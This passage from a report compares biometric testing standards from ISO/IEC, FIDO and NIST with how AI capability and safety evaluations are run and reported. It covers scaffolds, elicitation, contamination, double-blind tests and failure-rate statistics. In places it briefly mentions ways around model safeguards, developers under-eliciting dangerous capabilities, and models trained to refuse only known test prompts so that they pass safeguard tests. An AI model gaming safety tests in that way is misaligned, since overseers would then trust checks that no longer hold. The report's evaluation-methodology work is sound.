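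| Minor hardware change that doesn't affect performance | Delta certification: an impact analysis and the vendor's own test data, reviewed by the laboratory |
| Major hardware change, or any that affects performance | New certification |
| Minor software change that doesn't affect matching, such as compiling for a new platform | Delta certification: an impact analysis |
| Major software change that affects matching, with the same sensor | Delta certification: a laboratory retest on data from the earlier test |
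| Any software change together with a new sensor | New certification |

The laboratory can reuse its old data only if the vendor never received them, because otherwise the vendor could have tuned the new software to those samples. Certificates for identity checks also expire after three years, even if nothing has changed.

### The same fields for an AI model

A language model has no sensor, but a tester still makes at least seven choices that can change its score: the model version, the system prompt, the tools and surrounding software, the sampling settings, the safeguards, any further training for the test, and the grader.

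A product name doesn't identify the exact model tested, because developers can replace the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) behind a product without renaming it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, kept its name between Marshall and colleagues' two tests but refused far more of the dangerous biology prompts in the second. The company that runs the model can also affect results, since some hosts compress models to save money and some limit how much text a model can take in. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, tells evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to record the version, the provider and any known details of how the provider runs the model. It also suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores, since a large gap may mean that the evaluator has a degraded copy.

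The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. Small changes in the wording of the system prompt or the task can matter. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments on draft voluntary guidelines. Princeton University's response, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. The researchers found that an agent, meaning a model that works through a task with tools, could fail or act differently when they reworded a request without changing its meaning.

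The software around a model, usually called a scaffold or harness, controls what the model sees, runs the tools it calls, and determines when to stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. The scaffold alone made a difference of 9.5 points, whereas papers often present a gain of two to four points as a meaningful advance between models.

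Other comparisons found much smaller effects. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists scores for Opus 4.5 on a related benchmark of 76.8% and 77.6% with two publicly available scaffolds, and 80.9% in the vendor's own report. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 tasks with three scaffolds and found that the choice of scaffold mainly affected token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number with all three.

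*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) helps explain the disagreement. It measures how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models. The similarity is 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, with wide uncertainty around both figures. In ISO/IEC's terms, a tester might be able to ignore the scaffold on the first benchmark but would be badly wrong to ignore it on the second. The paper recommends varying the scaffold when the aim is to measure the model. A tester measuring a finished product can keep the scaffold fixed, because it is part of the system.

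Scaffolds affect safety scores too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models both directly and inside several scaffolds. Three of the scaffolds made an identical series of four calls to the model and differed only in their instructions. The size of the scaffolds' effect, and sometimes its direction, varied with the benchmark. A developer therefore can't measure the safety of a plain chatbot and assume the figure holds for an agent built on the same model.

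Sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and the reasoning effort, which controls how long it works before answering. A temperature of zero doesn't make a test repeatable, partly because a provider's computers process requests in varying batches. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on 15 customer-service tasks with four scaffolds, all at a temperature of zero. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by as much as 0.267, or four tasks. The paper estimates the noise from running a test only once at 0.133, or two tasks. This is a good reason to report the settings and the number of runs, but the result is weak evidence of how much any scaffold helps.

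Whether the safeguards were on can matter more than any of these settings. SecureBio found that a model can refuse most questions in a biology test set, so a score with safeguards on may reveal very little about the model's knowledge. Under the network's guidance, evaluators should state whether safeguards were on and why, and describe any attempts to get around them.

Testers sometimes also train the model further, to stop it from refusing requests or to teach it the format of the tasks. They are then measuring a model that ordinary customers never use. This is reasonable if the developer plans to release the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), because anyone who downloads them can do the same training. The report has to describe the training, or readers will assume the score applies to the ordinary product.

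The last field is the grader. Faulty graders distort results in ways that are hard to see in an average. The Princeton researchers found errors in the answer key of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. When they kept only tasks without known grading errors, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own success, because confident, correct answers were no longer penalised. In the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* tests, two scaffolds gave the agent a different copy of a programming tool from the one the grader used, which caused the grader to crash in 13 trials. The network advises evaluators to use the same graders and scoring criteria for every model, even when they adapt the prompts to each one.

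Few published results contain this information. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and checked them for a very short list of settings. At least one setting was missing from 96.5% of the results, and temperature was missing from 93.9%. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, they had both a developer's result and an outsider's. The outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers none. Some of the missing settings may be in appendices that the automated collection didn't reach, so the true figures could be somewhat better, but this doesn't help a reader who has only the score.

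### A low score may reflect a weak test

Filling in all seven fields would make an AI test about as well described as a good biometric one, but it might not show whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability. Biometric testers hardly have this problem, because a matching algorithm given two stored images returns its score, and the tester can't get a better one by asking differently. A language model may also fail because it misunderstood the prompt, refused, or ran out of tokens. One of the scaffolds in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* stops any command that runs for more than 30 seconds, which could make a model fail a task it was otherwise able to do.

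A genuine success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that it didn't do it in this set-up. Evaluators therefore treat a capability score as a lower bound, and put great weight on elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full ability. The bound can fail if a model scores too high by finding the answers online or exploiting a fault in the grader. It also doesn't apply to behaviour tests. Measuring how often a model deceives its users requires realistic conditions, and there is no best performance to bring out.

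Biometric testers also do some elicitation. ISO/IEC recommends making any adjustments for optimal performance before data collection in scenario and operational tests, and vendors may advise on the settings. This works because a vendor wants its product to do well and will complain about a bad set-up. A developer that tests its own model for dangerous capabilities has the opposite incentive, so letting it choose the settings can ruin the test. A low score can mean a faster release and fewer expensive safeguards, and nobody inside the company has a commercial reason to complain that the test was too weak.

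### What to report about elicitation

The network's guidance treats elicitation as an experiment. Evaluators try different prompts and settings, and record each change, the reason for it and its effect, including the settings they discarded. They should tune on questions that don't count toward the final score. Otherwise they may end up with a prompt that suits the scored questions in particular, which would make the score too high. The guidance suggests looking closely at two to five questions first, then tuning on 70–80% of the set and keeping 20–30% for the reported result.

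The split leaves few questions for the final score when the test set is small. An evaluator who starts with 60 questions would have only 12 to 18 left. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb. An evaluator with a small set of expert-written questions may do better to tune on similar questions from elsewhere.

A mandatory report could include this record fairly easily, but it is harder to say how much effort is enough. Hours of work are a poor measure, because a skilled person may achieve in a day what a novice can't in a month. It would be more useful to require two scores for each capability test, one with a common public scaffold and fixed settings, and one with the best set-up the tester could find. Opus 4.5's scores of 45.9% and 55.4% on SWE-bench Pro are roughly such a pair. Readers could use the scores from the common set-up to compare developers. The gap between the two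 scores would show whether the tester's own work had improved the result, and a developer whose best set-up barely beat the public one would need to explain why.

A shared scaffold would suit some models better than others. Biometric testers face the same problem, and ISO/IEC warns that running every algorithm on one shared set of images may favour some systems. If a model is tested with more than one scaffold, its highest score should be used to judge danger.

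### When the released model differs from the tested one

Developers often have good reasons to test something other than the final product. They may test an earlier checkpoint because they need to start before training ends. They may turn the safeguards off to see what the model could do without them. The customer gets a later checkpoint with safeguards on, perhaps with a different system prompt and more tools.

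ISO/IEC's rule about thresholds suggests that the report should give the tested configuration, and the released one wherever it differs. The developer should also explain whether each difference probably raises or lowers the result. Turning safeguards off, for example, will usually raise a dangerous-capability score, so that difference errs on the side of caution. If later training or extra tools could make the released model more capable than the tested one, the developer should repeat at least part of the test on the final version, because a rerun is stronger evidence than an argument about the likely effect.

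### When an update should require a new test

FIDO's rules for hardware and software changes depend heavily on whether the change affects performance. A fingerprint company can often tell, because it knows which part of its software does the matching. An AI developer that trains a model to be better at spreadsheets can't tell without a test whether the model has also become better at breaking into computers. Any change to the model's weights should therefore count as a change in performance until a test shows otherwise.

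FIDO's retest on stored data would work well for this. The evaluator can run the old questions on the new model without recruiting volunteers, provided the developer hasn't trained on those questions. But prompts tuned for the old model may work poorly on the new one, so the evaluator would also need to do some fresh elicitation. If the scores hardly change after that, a short supplement to the original report should be enough.

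Changes around the model are harder to handle, because companies can edit a system prompt every week and no one will run a full evaluation each time. An AI version of the Allowed Integration Document could help, with the developer listing the tools, safeguard settings and computing budgets that the evaluation covers. Anything outside the list would need a new test. This approach is weaker for AI than for fingerprint sensors, because a laboratory can test the thinnest and thickest glass, but combinations of software tools have no obvious extremes, and two tools that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. The list would be useless for a model with downloadable weights, since the developer can't stop anyone from ignoring it.

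In FIDO's identity-check programme, a vendor that makes a significant software update must send an impact analysis to the secretariat, which decides whether the product needs a delta certification, a new certification or neither. However, the vendor chooses which updates to call significant. An AI regulator could narrow that discretion by requiring developers to report every change to the weights or safeguards.

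An AI report can also go out of date even when the model has not changed. A matcher will give the same error rates on the same stored images in five years, but a better scaffold or a new way around the safeguards can suddenly make an old model more dangerous. FIDO's three-year expiry would be far too long for AI reports. A reporting rule could make them expire after some months, and require an earlier retest if an outsider gets a much higher score from the released model.

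FIDO can suspend a certificate when it learns of a possible problem, and revokes it if the vendor hasn't resolved the matter within 180 days. During a suspension, it removes the product from its public list without an announcement. For AI safety results, a suspension notice would have to be public and attached to the original report, because people will keep quoting the old score.

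## Choosing, protecting and documenting the test data

The same system can have very different error rates on different people, pictures or questions, so a report must describe both the system and the test data. ISO/IEC begins with the kind of test, because it largely determines where the data come from and how well the tester knows the right answers.

### Three kinds of test

An annex to Part 1 of ISO/IEC 19795 compares technology, scenario and operational evaluations. The table gives the main differences. Its last row, which isn't in the standard, gives the nearest counterpart in AI testing.

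| | Technology | Scenario | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester examines | A component, such as the matching algorithm | The whole system | The whole system |
| Source of the samples | Stored recordings | Volunteers in a simulated use | Real users |
| How well the tester knows the truth | Well, apart from labelling errors | Well, apart from labelling errors and unnoticed misbehaviour | Depends on the controls at the site |
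| Repeatability | Repeatable | Partly repeatable | Not repeatable |
| Nearest AI counterpart | Benchmark | Controlled study of people using a model | Monitoring after release |

In a technology evaluation, every stored picture has a label identifying the person. Some labels are wrong, for instance when two merged databases hold the same person under different names. In a scenario evaluation, a volunteer may put the wrong finger on the sensor while nobody is watching. The problem is more serious in an operational evaluation. If someone gets through an airport gate on a stranger's passport, the gate records a successful match and the operator doesn't know it was an error. Operators can usually count only decisions, such as how many travellers the gate accepted.

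A buyer may run all three tests in turn, first on stored images to rule out weak algorithms, then with volunteers at a mock gate, and finally at the airport.

### Where the AI counterparts fit loosely

A benchmark resembles a technology evaluation because the tester can give every model the same stored questions. But a model's answers can vary even at fixed settings, so a second run may give a different result. The resemblance is even weaker for agents, because a model's action at one step of a simulated break-in affects what it sees at the next. Two runs of the same task can therefore contain quite different material.

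Controlled studies of people are closer to scenario evaluations. In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with a model's help and another without it, and the researchers compare the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) lists uplift studies, benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) as types of biosecurity evaluation. The Forum is an industry body whose members develop AI models.

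The tester at a mock airport gate knows who each volunteer is and can mark every decision right or wrong. An uplift study estimates a difference between two groups and has no known correct value to check that estimate against. ISO/IEC also recommends that the volunteers' motivation and training match those of the system's future users. But researchers studying biological weapons can't recruit people who want to build one, and they must replace the real task with a safe substitute.

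The three types of biometric evaluation do not include red-teaming, because Part 1 excludes people who try to subvert the system. NIST included it in its programme for AI applications. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications for tests at three levels: model testing, red-teaming and field testing. NIST defines field testing as regular use "in pseudo-real world conditions". In ISO/IEC's terms, that is a scenario evaluation, so the pilot had no operational level.

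Monitoring after release is the nearest equivalent to an operational evaluation, and it has the same difficulty in establishing the ground truth. A company can count the requests its safeguards block and have people review them, but it has no comparable list of the harmful requests that got through, and it rarely learns what a user did with an answer. The refusal rates on live traffic that Anthropic published for its classifiers are based on counts of blocked requests. Monitoring can reveal new forms of misuse, but a company can't estimate its miss rate unless it also checks a sample of the traffic it allowed.

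ISO/IEC requires the report to describe the stored data, the scenario or the real application, depending on the type of evaluation. An AI rule could easily include the same requirement, which would stop a developer from presenting a good benchmark result as evidence about real use.

### ISO/IEC's rules for choosing the data

The tester must not use people whose biometric characteristics the developer used to develop or tune the system. This is stricter than a ban on reusing pictures, because it also excludes new photographs of anyone whose face was used to train the matcher. The equivalent rule in AI would exclude reworded versions of questions from the model's training data.

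The test group should also resemble the people who will use the system. ISO/IEC warns that volunteers may not, and that people with disabilities, for example, could be under-represented. The tester may have to choose among the volunteers to correct this. The report must give the group's demographics, how the tester assembled the group, and how closely it matches the target population.

An AI test has two target populations: the people who might use the model and the requests they might send. Questions written by virologists may represent an expert's requests well but a novice's badly. A report should therefore state who wrote the questions, which users they had in mind and how they chose which questions to keep. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, the Canadian government department that hosts the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends that evaluators describe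 the tasks and languages in a dataset, state whether it is public, and give its date. The date matters because the right answers to some questions, such as who is prime minister of Canada, change over time.

Testers may discard samples only under formal criteria set in advance, and must report the criteria and the number discarded. One ISO/IEC example is a rule excluding any fingerprint with a captured area under 0.25 square centimetres. Without such a rule, a tester could look at the failures and find a reason to drop each one.

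AI testers often have good reason to drop questions, because some are impossible or have a wrong answer in the key. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. The tester examines the 40 failures and removes ten faulty questions, which raises the score to 67%. The 60 successes probably include faulty questions too, where the model happened to match the key, but nobody has looked for them. The tester should check all 100 questions, or at least a random sample of the successes, and publish the score before and after the correction.

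A tester who uses artificial data must describe how they made the samples and why they think them suitable, and must report the results separately from those on real data. ISO/IEC explains that artificial images allow tighter control but are less likely to reflect real use. It adds that these images tend to favour systems that model faces in the same way as the software that generated them. Test questions written by an AI model may have a similar bias towards related models. A separate score for questions written by people would help readers detect this bias.

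### How NIST tests face recognition on hidden images

NIST now calls the recognition part of its programme the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on its own computers and doesn't give them the test images. For the video track, NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) asks developers to sign an agreement, make their software work with a published programming interface, run it through a validation package and send it encrypted.

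Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, describe NIST's controls on testing. NIST first checks that the software gives the same outputs on its machines as on the developer's. It supplies no training images, and the software may not adapt to the images it processes or contact a server. If it tries to contact a server, NIST stops all the developer's tests and deletes its reports.

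NIST lets a developer submit only one algorithm every four months, a limit still in place in April 2025. The limit is partly meant to slow developers from tuning their software to the test. Keeping the test images hidden doesn't prevent this tuning, because every published score reveals a little information. A developer that could submit a hundred variants a week could keep whichever scored best and gradually fit its product to images it had never seen.

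NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) shows how much a tester can publish about hidden test data. It covers 203 algorithms from 51 companies and one university. The main dataset contained 26.6 million portrait photographs of 12.3 million people. NIST also used 3.2 million webcam pictures, 200,000 side views and 2.5 million pictures by photojournalists and amateurs. It published the results for each developer by name.

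The photojournalism and amateur pictures came from the internet, and NIST acknowledged that they were "not truly sequestered", although developers did not know which ones it had chosen. Developers kept their training data secret, so NIST couldn't check directly whether an algorithm had been trained on photographs of anyone in the test. It relied instead on withholding the police photographs from developers.

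Even this carefully managed collection contained errors that affected the results. NIST inspected the searches in which the best algorithms failed to find the right person. Some failures were genuine, for example where a face had aged or was injured. Others came from pictures of objects, side views filed as portraits, and wrong identity labels. In one test, which used only the most recent photograph of each of 12 million people, removing the known faulty images cut an NEC algorithm's miss rate from 0.25% to 0.08%, so about two-thirds of its apparent misses came from faults in the data. NIST published both figures. As systems improve, labelling errors make up a larger share of the remaining misses, and AI benchmarks on which models score above 90% probably need the same inspection.

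By March 2026, developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to the one-to-one comparison track, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. By default, NIST compares them at a false match rate of one in a million, so the tables have the common operating point that Part 1 does not require. Iris ID's first entry ranked 112th in its best category, where it failed to match about 1.1% of genuine pairs. A buyer still has to check whether that algorithm is the one on sale, because NIST accepts submissions that are neither commercially available nor in use.

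### NIST's hidden tests for AI

In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that applies much of this arrangement to AI models. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) as a voluntary test on data that participants can't see. In one track, data providers supply an unpublished dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform on it. In the other, model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others on the same data.

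The first three tasks all give a model images and text and ask for a text answer:

| Task | Trials | Measure | First result, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the state of a quantum dot, a tiny semiconductor device, from a chart | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
| Decide whether software has correctly identified variants in a stretch of genome | 10,000 | Average of the two error rates | 0.561 (0.549–0.572) |
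| Decide whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Weighted sum of the two error rates | 0.069 (0.031–0.104) |

The results in NIST's *AITE Test Results* all come from one system, "Example Model 1", the only one NIST had at launch. On the genome task, Example Model 1's average error rate was worse than the 0.5 that a model would get by always giving the same answer. Such a model would make every possible error of one kind and none of the other.

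The meaning of the quantum result depends on how NIST calculates the measure. The model gives a probability for each of three states. If the correct state counts as one and the others as zero, a model that always answered one-third for each would score 0.22 when the tester averages the squared errors over the three states, and 0.67 when the tester adds them. Example Model 1's score of 0.27 is worse than that guess under the first method and much better under the second, so readers need the exact formula beside the score.

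For the genome task, NIST uses the kind of single-number summary that ISO/IEC deprecates. The public safety measure weights the two errors differently, which Part 1 permits under its conditions for an overall figure.

NIST (2026) plans to publish the dataset, task, model name, measure, scores and uncertainty for each eligible model. Including uncertainty goes beyond Part 1, where it is optional. The list leaves out prompts, sampling settings and any record of elicitation, so it documents the data better than the test set-up. NIST also names the organisation behind every submission and posts all the results, so a developer can't hide a poor score after submitting a model, though it can choose not to submit one.

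NIST plans four phases. It will first accept a very limited number of extra tests and models, then a wider variety, then a large number, and finally keep adding them as needs change. It hopes eventually to have hundreds of tasks and enough security for sensitive government data, but has set no dates for the later phases. Under NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* guidance, readers should not expect a model to perform similarly on new data or tasks, or treat a result as an endorsement.

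In AITE, a government body holds the data, runs the test and publishes every result. None of the first three tasks is an AI safety evaluation, but the same arrangement could be used for tests of dangerous capabilities.

### Contamination

AI testers need hidden data even more than biometric testers do, because developers train models on text from the internet, and published test questions easily end up in it. Some evaluators add a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that developers can use to find the test and remove it from training data, or that others can use to check whether a model has seen the test. ISED accepts this as a way to detect contamination but warns that it is hard to keep any public material out of training data. Developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training, and these may not contain the string.

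ISED proposes keeping part of each test unpublished and using it as a control. Suppose an evaluator splits a test at random and publishes half. If a model has memorised a share m of the published questions, and answers the others as well as it answers the hidden half, its score on the published half is P = m + (1 − m)H, where H is its score on the hidden half. Rearranging gives m = (P − H) / (1 − H). A model that scores 65% on the published half and 50% on the hidden half has probably memorised about 30% of the published questions. But with only 50 questions in each half, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

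The calculation also misses some contamination. Training on imitations of the published questions may raise both scores, in which case the gap understates the effect. ISED concludes that evaluators must withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce the risk substantially, but that they still disagree about how much.

Contamination affects a safety report differently depending on the kind of test. A model that has memorised the answers to a biology test looks more dangerous than it is, and the developer has good reason to point this out. Contamination of a safeguard test is worse because it can make the model look safer than it is. If a developer trains its model to refuse the known test requests, the model can score almost perfectly and still answer the same requests when they are reworded. A safeguard test therefore needs unpublished requests, even if the test contains nothing hazardous.

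Recent evidence of how much contamination inflates benchmark scores is limited. ISED calls contamination well established, and Google DeepMind gave it as a main reason for a new testing method in August 2026, but neither included an estimate of the inflation in the post where it said so. A reporting rule would help if it required a score on a hidden test set next to every public benchmark score.

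### Hiding the test from the developer and the model from the tester

NIST can keep its images secret because face recognition companies hand over their software. Developers of the most capable AI models rarely hand over the weights, which are very valuable to competitors. An outside evaluator usually has to send its questions to the developer's servers and rely on the developer's promise not to record them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluations of proprietary systems need to protect the privacy of both sides.

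*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test of this idea at Google DeepMind. The model processed the questions inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents neither side could read, and cryptographic checks confirmed that the protection was in place. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluation organisation AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts from the benchmark developer MLCommons, while Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. The evaluators did not see the model's weights, and Google did not see the prompts or the answers.

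A 2024 trial between Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used only public material, so the 2026 pilot was the first with real secrets on both sides. The pilot's approach is a promising substitute for NIST's arrangement, but it is less independent because the enclaves ran on Google's own cloud and the evaluators had to trust the cryptographic evidence. NIST controls the computers on which it tests face recognition. Flash-Lite is also a small model, and a long agent test with many tools would be harder to fit into an enclave.

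The method protects the questions but doesn't ensure that they are good. If Google can't see the prompts, it can't point out a wrong answer in the answer key, so a third party still has to inspect the test.

### What evaluators may keep from the public

Biometric testers withhold pictures to prevent developers from tuning their systems to the test and to protect privacy. ISO/IEC forbids testers to release the identities of test subjects, and they may have to delete a person's data on request. Some AI tests have a further reason for secrecy, since a detailed question and answer about making a pathogen more dangerous could help someone do it.

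When withheld test material can be published depends on why it was withheld. An evaluator can publish ordinary test questions when it retires the test, because contamination no longer matters. It can disclose a way around a safeguard once the developer has fixed the fault. A working recipe for a weapon stays dangerous however old the test is. A report should therefore give the reason for each omission and when, if ever, that reason will stop applying.

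The Frontier Model Forum proposes three tiers of disclosure: to the public, among trusted networks of experts and agencies, and privately to those who need the information to act. ISED makes maximum transparency the default and lists what evaluators may withhold.

| Material | Frontier Model Forum | ISED |
|---|---|---|
| General method and main findings | Public, unless a finding reveals a specific threat | Public |
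| Example questions | Public, without hazardous details | Synthetic examples where real ones are unsafe |
| Hazardous test sets | Private, for those who need them to make decisions | Vetted recipients with a legitimate need |
| Ways to exploit a particular model | Private until fixed, or for a set time such as 12 months | Developers and trusted public institutions |
| Elicitation | Trusted networks for the details; the effort spent may be public | Settings and prompts public, except what would help attackers |

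The Forum and ISED agree on the most hazardous material. They differ more on elicitation, which readers need to know about to interpret a low score. The Forum reports that many of its experts wanted to publish these details but that they did not reach a consensus. It would allow the hours spent on elicitation to be made public, but these are a weak substitute for the details. ISED's approach is better for ordinary settings and prompts, because most of them give an attacker nothing useful.

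The Forum also lets disclosure depend on the result. Some of its experts want more transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since outsiders need to check the claim and the details are less likely to help anyone cause harm. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, a developer might publish only the overall level of risk. This is sensible for a single report, but if it were a general rule, readers would learn to treat a short report as a sign of danger, and developers could decide how much to reveal after seeing their own results.

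A regulator could adapt ISO/IEC's rule on discarded samples by requiring developers to set their criteria for withholding material before the test and to report how many items they withheld under each one. Whatever the result, every public report would include the dataset's size and date, who wrote and checked it, the skills it covers, and a harmless example. The regulator or an approved evaluator would see the rest. Developers could also publish a cryptographic hash of the test set, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, so that an inspector could later confirm which questions they had used.

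This arrangement works only if the public can see the rules of the test, even when it can't see the test data. In August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. The administration later declined to release key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. NIST has kept its face images secret for years while publishing its test plans, error measures and results, so a government can protect test data without hiding the method. There may still be good reasons to keep parts of a hacking test secret.

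## How large a test must be and how uncertain its result is

Even with good test data, an error rate is an estimate, because a different sample of people or prompts from the same source would give a slightly different figure. How much the figure is likely to vary depends largely on the size of the test, for which ISO/IEC gives two rules of thumb.

### The Rule of 3 and the Rule of 30

The Rule of 3 gives an upper limit on the true error rate when a test produces no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n. In ISO/IEC's example, 300 independent trials without an error support a claim that the error rate is 1% or less. They neither support nor refute a claim of 0.1%, which would take 3,000 error-free trials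 to support.

The Rule of 30 applies when errors do occur. With at least 30 errors, the tester can be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the observed one. For example, if 3,000 independent trials produce 30 errors, the observed rate is 1% and the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 1.3%. The rule works because the number of errors varies between tests by roughly the square root of its average. The square root of 30 is about 5.5. A 90% range extends 1.645 times that far on each side, which is about nine errors, or 30% of 30.

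More precise results need many more errors. The first two columns below are from ISO/IEC, and the others follow from them.

| Precision, with 90% confidence | Errors needed | Trials if the error rate is 1% | Trials if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50% | 11 | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| Within 30% | 30 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Within 10% | 260 | 26,000 | 260,000 |

Anthropic's researchers found one, two and five serious vulnerabilities in three of their classifier systems. All three counts are too low to meet even the loosest of these levels.

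### Repeated attempts by the same people

ISO/IEC warns that both rules overstate the confidence that biometric results deserve. The rules assume independent trials, in which one result does not help predict another. But error rates differ from person to person. Biometric testers call someone whom the system often fails to recognise a "goat". A "lamb" is someone whose stored reference is falsely matched unusually often, and a "wolf" is someone whose samples often match other people's references. A goat who fails the first attempt will probably fail the second too, so the second attempt adds little information.

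Ten comparisons from each of 100 people give less certainty than one from each of 1,000, because repeated attempts by the same person are not independent. Complete independence is expensive, though. A test with 30,000 independent non-mated comparisons would need 60,000 people, since each comparison needs its own pair. Recruiting people also costs much more than asking them to try again, and ISO/IEC accepts that several attempts from fewer people often give a more precise result for the same money. The tester must still recruit as many people as practicable and allow for repeated attempts when calculating the uncertainty.

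For n people who each make m attempts, the estimated variance of the false non-match rate is:

variance = [ (a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²) / (m²n) − p² ] / (n − 1)

Here a₁ is the number of failures by the first person, a₂ the number by the second, and so on. The overall failure rate is p. The square root of the variance is the standard error, a typical distance between the estimate and the true rate. Because the formula squares each person's number of failures, the variance is larger when a few people account for most of the failures.

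A tester can apply the formula to an AI safeguard by treating prompts as people. Suppose the tester sends each of 100 harmful prompts ten times, and the safeguard fails on 20 of the 1,000 attempts. The failure rate is 2%, but its uncertainty depends on how the failures are spread across the prompts.

| Step | Two prompts fail all ten times | Twenty prompts fail once each |
|---|---|---|
| Add the squared failures | 2 × 10² = 200 | 20 × 1² = 20 |
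| Divide by m²n = 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Subtract p² = 0.0004 | 0.0196 | 0.0016 |
| Divide by n − 1 = 99 | 0.000198 | 0.0000162 |
| Take the square root | 1.4 percentage points | 0.4 percentage points |

A tester who treated all 1,000 attempts as independent would get a standard error of about 0.4 points in both cases. That is about right when the failures are spread across many prompts, but less than a third of the correct figure when two prompts cause them all. In the second case, the last nine attempts at each prompt gave the same result as the first, so the tester would have learned as much by sending each prompt once.

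Failures cluster in practice. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran each test prompt three times on each model. It found no failures in 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs, while a small subset of pairs accounted for most of the failures. Three attempts can also miss many failures, since a prompt that gets a harmful answer one time in ten will pass all three 73% of the time.

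More attempts per prompt improve an estimate only up to a point. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates settled after about 20–50 attempts per prompt. After that, it is usually better to add new prompts. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared smaller numbers of responses with the majority verdict of 20. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response agreed with that verdict 92.5% of the time, and three responses agreed 95% of the time. This agreement is not enough to justify so few attempts, because a majority verdict is a lenient measure of safety that still counts a prompt as safe if it gets a harmful answer five times in 20.

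### How FIDO decides that a test is large enough

The FIDO Alliance uses these statistics to make a pass-or-fail decision. It requires at least 25 test subjects for its lower levels of certification. For the higher levels, it requires 245 for biometric components and 100 for remote face checks.

The figure of 245 comes from the Rule of 3. A laboratory can compare every subject with every other, and 245 subjects make 29,890 pairs. If none of the pairs produces a false acceptance, the 95% upper limit is 3/29,890, or 0.01%, which is FIDO's limit for the higher component levels. (A false acceptance is a false match counted over a whole transaction, which may include several attempts.)

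When 245 people are all compared with one another, the pairs are not independent, because each person appears in 244 of them. Only 122 pairs could be formed without using anyone twice, and 122 trials without an error would only support a claim that the error rate is below about 2.5%. ISO/IEC considers this too pessimistic, because the correlation between pairs can be low and comparing everyone with everyone gives a more precise result than using each person once. But the real confidence is still lower than the Rule of 3 suggests when it is applied to all the pairs.

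FIDO also lets a laboratory count up to four fingers, or both eyes, of one person as separate subjects, as long as at least 123 different people take part. This makes the test cheaper but its result less certain. ISO/IEC allows separate enrolments for different fingers but forbids testers to count them as different people when calculating statistical significance.

When errors do occur, the laboratory uses a method called bootstrapping, which estimates how much the result would vary by resampling the data:

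1. The laboratory draws 245 subjects at random from the original 245. It can draw the same person more than once, so some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each subject drawn, it samples other people's references and that subject's own transactions in the same way.
3. It calculates the false accept rate for this artificial test.
4. It repeats the process at least 1,000 times and finds the value that 80% of the results fall below. The product passes if this value is under the limit.

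Bootstrapping accounts for clustering. If one person caused most of the errors, the artificial tests that include that person twice will have far more errors than those that leave the person out, and the upper limit will rise. Bootstrapping doesn't work when the real test had no errors, because every artificial test would also have none. In that case, the laboratory uses the Rule of 3 with 1.61 in place of 3 to match the 80% confidence level.

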